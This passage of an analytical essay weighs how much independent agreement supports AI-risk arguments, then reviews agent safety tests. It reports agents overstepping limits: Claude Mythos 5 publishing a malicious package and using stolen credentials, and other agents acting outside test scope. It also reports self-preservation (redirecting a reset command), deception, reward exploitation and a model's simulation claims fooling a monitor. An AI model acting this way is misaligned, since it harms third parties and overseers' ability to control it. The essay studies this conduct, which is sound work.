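Anyone who looks for forerunners of an idea will find the people who had it and overlook those who considered and rejected it. Merton noticed a similar gap in the history of science, where we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. In the example above, a thinker rejects the worry with probability 0.4 if it is sound and 0.8 if it isn't, so each independent rejection halves the odds that it is sound. Five unrecorded rejections would more than cancel three endorsements, leaving odds of 27/32 to 4, or a probability of about 17%, which is lower than at the start.

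Some rejections are on record. Kolman dismissed Wiener's warnings, and Schmidhuber is not especially worried. But a rejection should count against the argument only if it was based on the argument's merits, and Kolman's may have been based on his politics. Steinbuch's silence isn't a rejection. These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it, since nobody has counted the thinkers who considered the worry and dropped it.

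People may also agree because they share a habit of mind. Many early cultures thought the Earth was flat, and they didn't need to learn this from one another, because it looks flat from the ground. People readily treat machines as persons, and a person made to serve might well want revenge.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a habit would make everyone endorse the worry, sound or not, and a 90% chance that people judge independently as before. The probability that three thinkers out of three endorse the worry is then about 0.29 if it is sound and 0.11 if it isn't. Their agreement raises the chance that it is sound from 20% to only 41%. Agreement among ten out of ten would raise it to only 21%, because ten independent thinkers would hardly ever all endorse the worry, and a shared habit would be the better explanation.

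We can reply by looking at the reasons people gave. Čapek's and Zhao Tingyang's accounts depend on treating the machine like a person. But Lem's regulator has no human motives and Dneprov's crabs have no minds, so that habit can't easily explain those cases. Omohundro's robot doesn't need human feelings either, but it reflects another habit, common among economists and computer scientists, of picturing intelligence as the pursuit of the highest score.

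Čapek, Zhao and Omohundro all describe machines that escape control, but they give different reasons, so they also agree less than they first appear to. Each reason has one supporter, so by the earlier figures each gets 43%, not 87%. Several separate routes to disaster could still be worse than one. If three routes each had an independent 20% chance of being real, the chance that at least one was real would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This argument is fair if the three writers started from their reasons, but less convincing if they started from the image of a machine revolt and found reasons for it afterwards.

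The same problem affects claims that China and the West now agree. In 2025 the newsletter Import AI said that a Shanghai AI Laboratory study of about 20 models had results similar to those of Western laboratories, and that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned of an "imagined convergence". Both could be partly right, because two laboratories can measure the same behaviour while their governments mean different things by "safety".

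### Tests on real systems

Tests of AI models can examine the core assumption that essays take for granted, because researchers can change one condition and see whether a model's behaviour changes. A test therefore deserves more weight than the opinion of another author on the list, which depends on what that author has read and is inclined to believe, provided that the test's design doesn't guarantee the result.

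Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, tested whether AI agents put their task before safety. Most of the team work at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications or the research institute of China Mobile, and some are in Singapore. They describe an ideal agent as one that picks the most useful action among those that stay below a limit on harm. A flawed agent considers every action and only subtracts a penalty, λ, from those above the limit, so it will exceed the limit when the gain in usefulness is larger than the penalty. If the permitted action would complete the task 30% of the time and the harmful one 90%, the flawed agent chooses the harmful one whenever λ is less than 0.6.

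Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote dilemmas set in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance, and the researchers kept only those that an automatic check scored above 9 out of 10. Each dilemma came with evidence, such as emails and logs, and a list of actions, half of them acceptable and half harmful. The agent chose an action and Gemini determined the consequences. This repeated until the agent picked an action that ended the episode or ran out of steps. Some dilemmas tempted the agent to protect itself. A finance agent, for example, could redirect a reset command to a dummy data partition. Others tempted the agent to serve someone's interests at the public's expense, for instance by switching off warnings to hide an error.

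Wang and colleagues tested ten American and Chinese models. Most misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so more than 98% of the time. Stronger reasoning made models less likely to rely on strategic deception and more likely to break the rules directly, with direct violations reaching 80%. When the researchers removed feedback from the environment, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 98.7%.

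The headline rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers selected sharp dilemmas and half the options were harmful. An agent choosing at random would also misbehave often. The differences between conditions are more informative, because the share of harmful options was the same in all of them.

Other Chinese teams have used different designs. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises AutoControl Arena, a system from a team at Fudan University. To keep the simulated world consistent, the system runs files, databases and tools with ordinary code and uses a language model only for dialogue and other changing details. Weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that agents continued to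 exploit flaws in their rewards and reuse unsafe tools, and that safety reminders gave only superficial protection. It also found that agents did not seem to become less safe from interacting with one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### When the test was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake.

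The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it used a free disposable email service to publish a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that all of this was a simulation.

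Anthropic then edited the evidence shown to the model at points in the record and re-ran it from there. When there were clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

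In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. All the models described their surroundings as simulated before doing harm. This time they were right, so the figures may not predict what they would do in a real system.

The Chinese studies and Anthropic's assessment both found that capable agents will do harm to finish a task. Their findings agree less on the rest of the AI risk argument. Wang and colleagues found agents protecting themselves, but in dilemmas the researchers had written that invited this behavior. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, although Mythos 5's claims about a simulation persuaded one of the automatic monitors that Anthropic later used to review the record. The results therefore support the claim about goal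 misspecification more than the claim that machines will resist being switched off.

### How independent are the experiments?

The hypotheses have a shared origin. Wang and colleagues cite Omohundro and Bostrom to explain why an agent might protect itself, and they refer readers to Anthropic's earlier experiments. This shared origin is less of a problem for experiments than for essays, because reading Omohundro may lead a researcher to test for self-preservation but can't make a model disable a warning system. Such reading can still influence which situations the researcher builds. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that many of the most worrying results come from stress tests in which researchers deliberately add conflicting instructions or threats of shutdown.

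That objection applies only partly to Anthropic's incidents, since nobody meant the models to reach real systems. But the same outside company built all four tests, and the models were instructed to carry out an attack in them. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, though it has given the evaluation group METR wide access for an independent investigation.

Britain's AI Security Institute provides a partial check. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute ran seven models 122 times and found 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 runs. Some prompts were badly configured, but in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute and Anthropic therefore mostly confirm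 each other's findings about one model.

Gemini's role in the Chinese study is a similar weakness. Gemini wrote the dilemmas and simulated their consequences. It was also one of the models tested, and its own result was above 98%. A quirk in how Gemini writes dilemmas could have affected all ten results. Another team could check this by having a different model write the dilemmas.

Developers in both countries, however, share training methods. They train models on large amounts of human text and then reward them for completing tasks and pleasing users. If this makes agents put the task first, then ten models that behave alike are good evidence about systems trained this way, which include most of the AI agents people now use, but they are not ten independent discoveries about intelligence. In Levins's terms, the training method is part of the core, and the countries and companies are the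 parts that vary. To learn whether capable machines in general behave this way, researchers would need to look for the behaviour in a capable system trained very differently.
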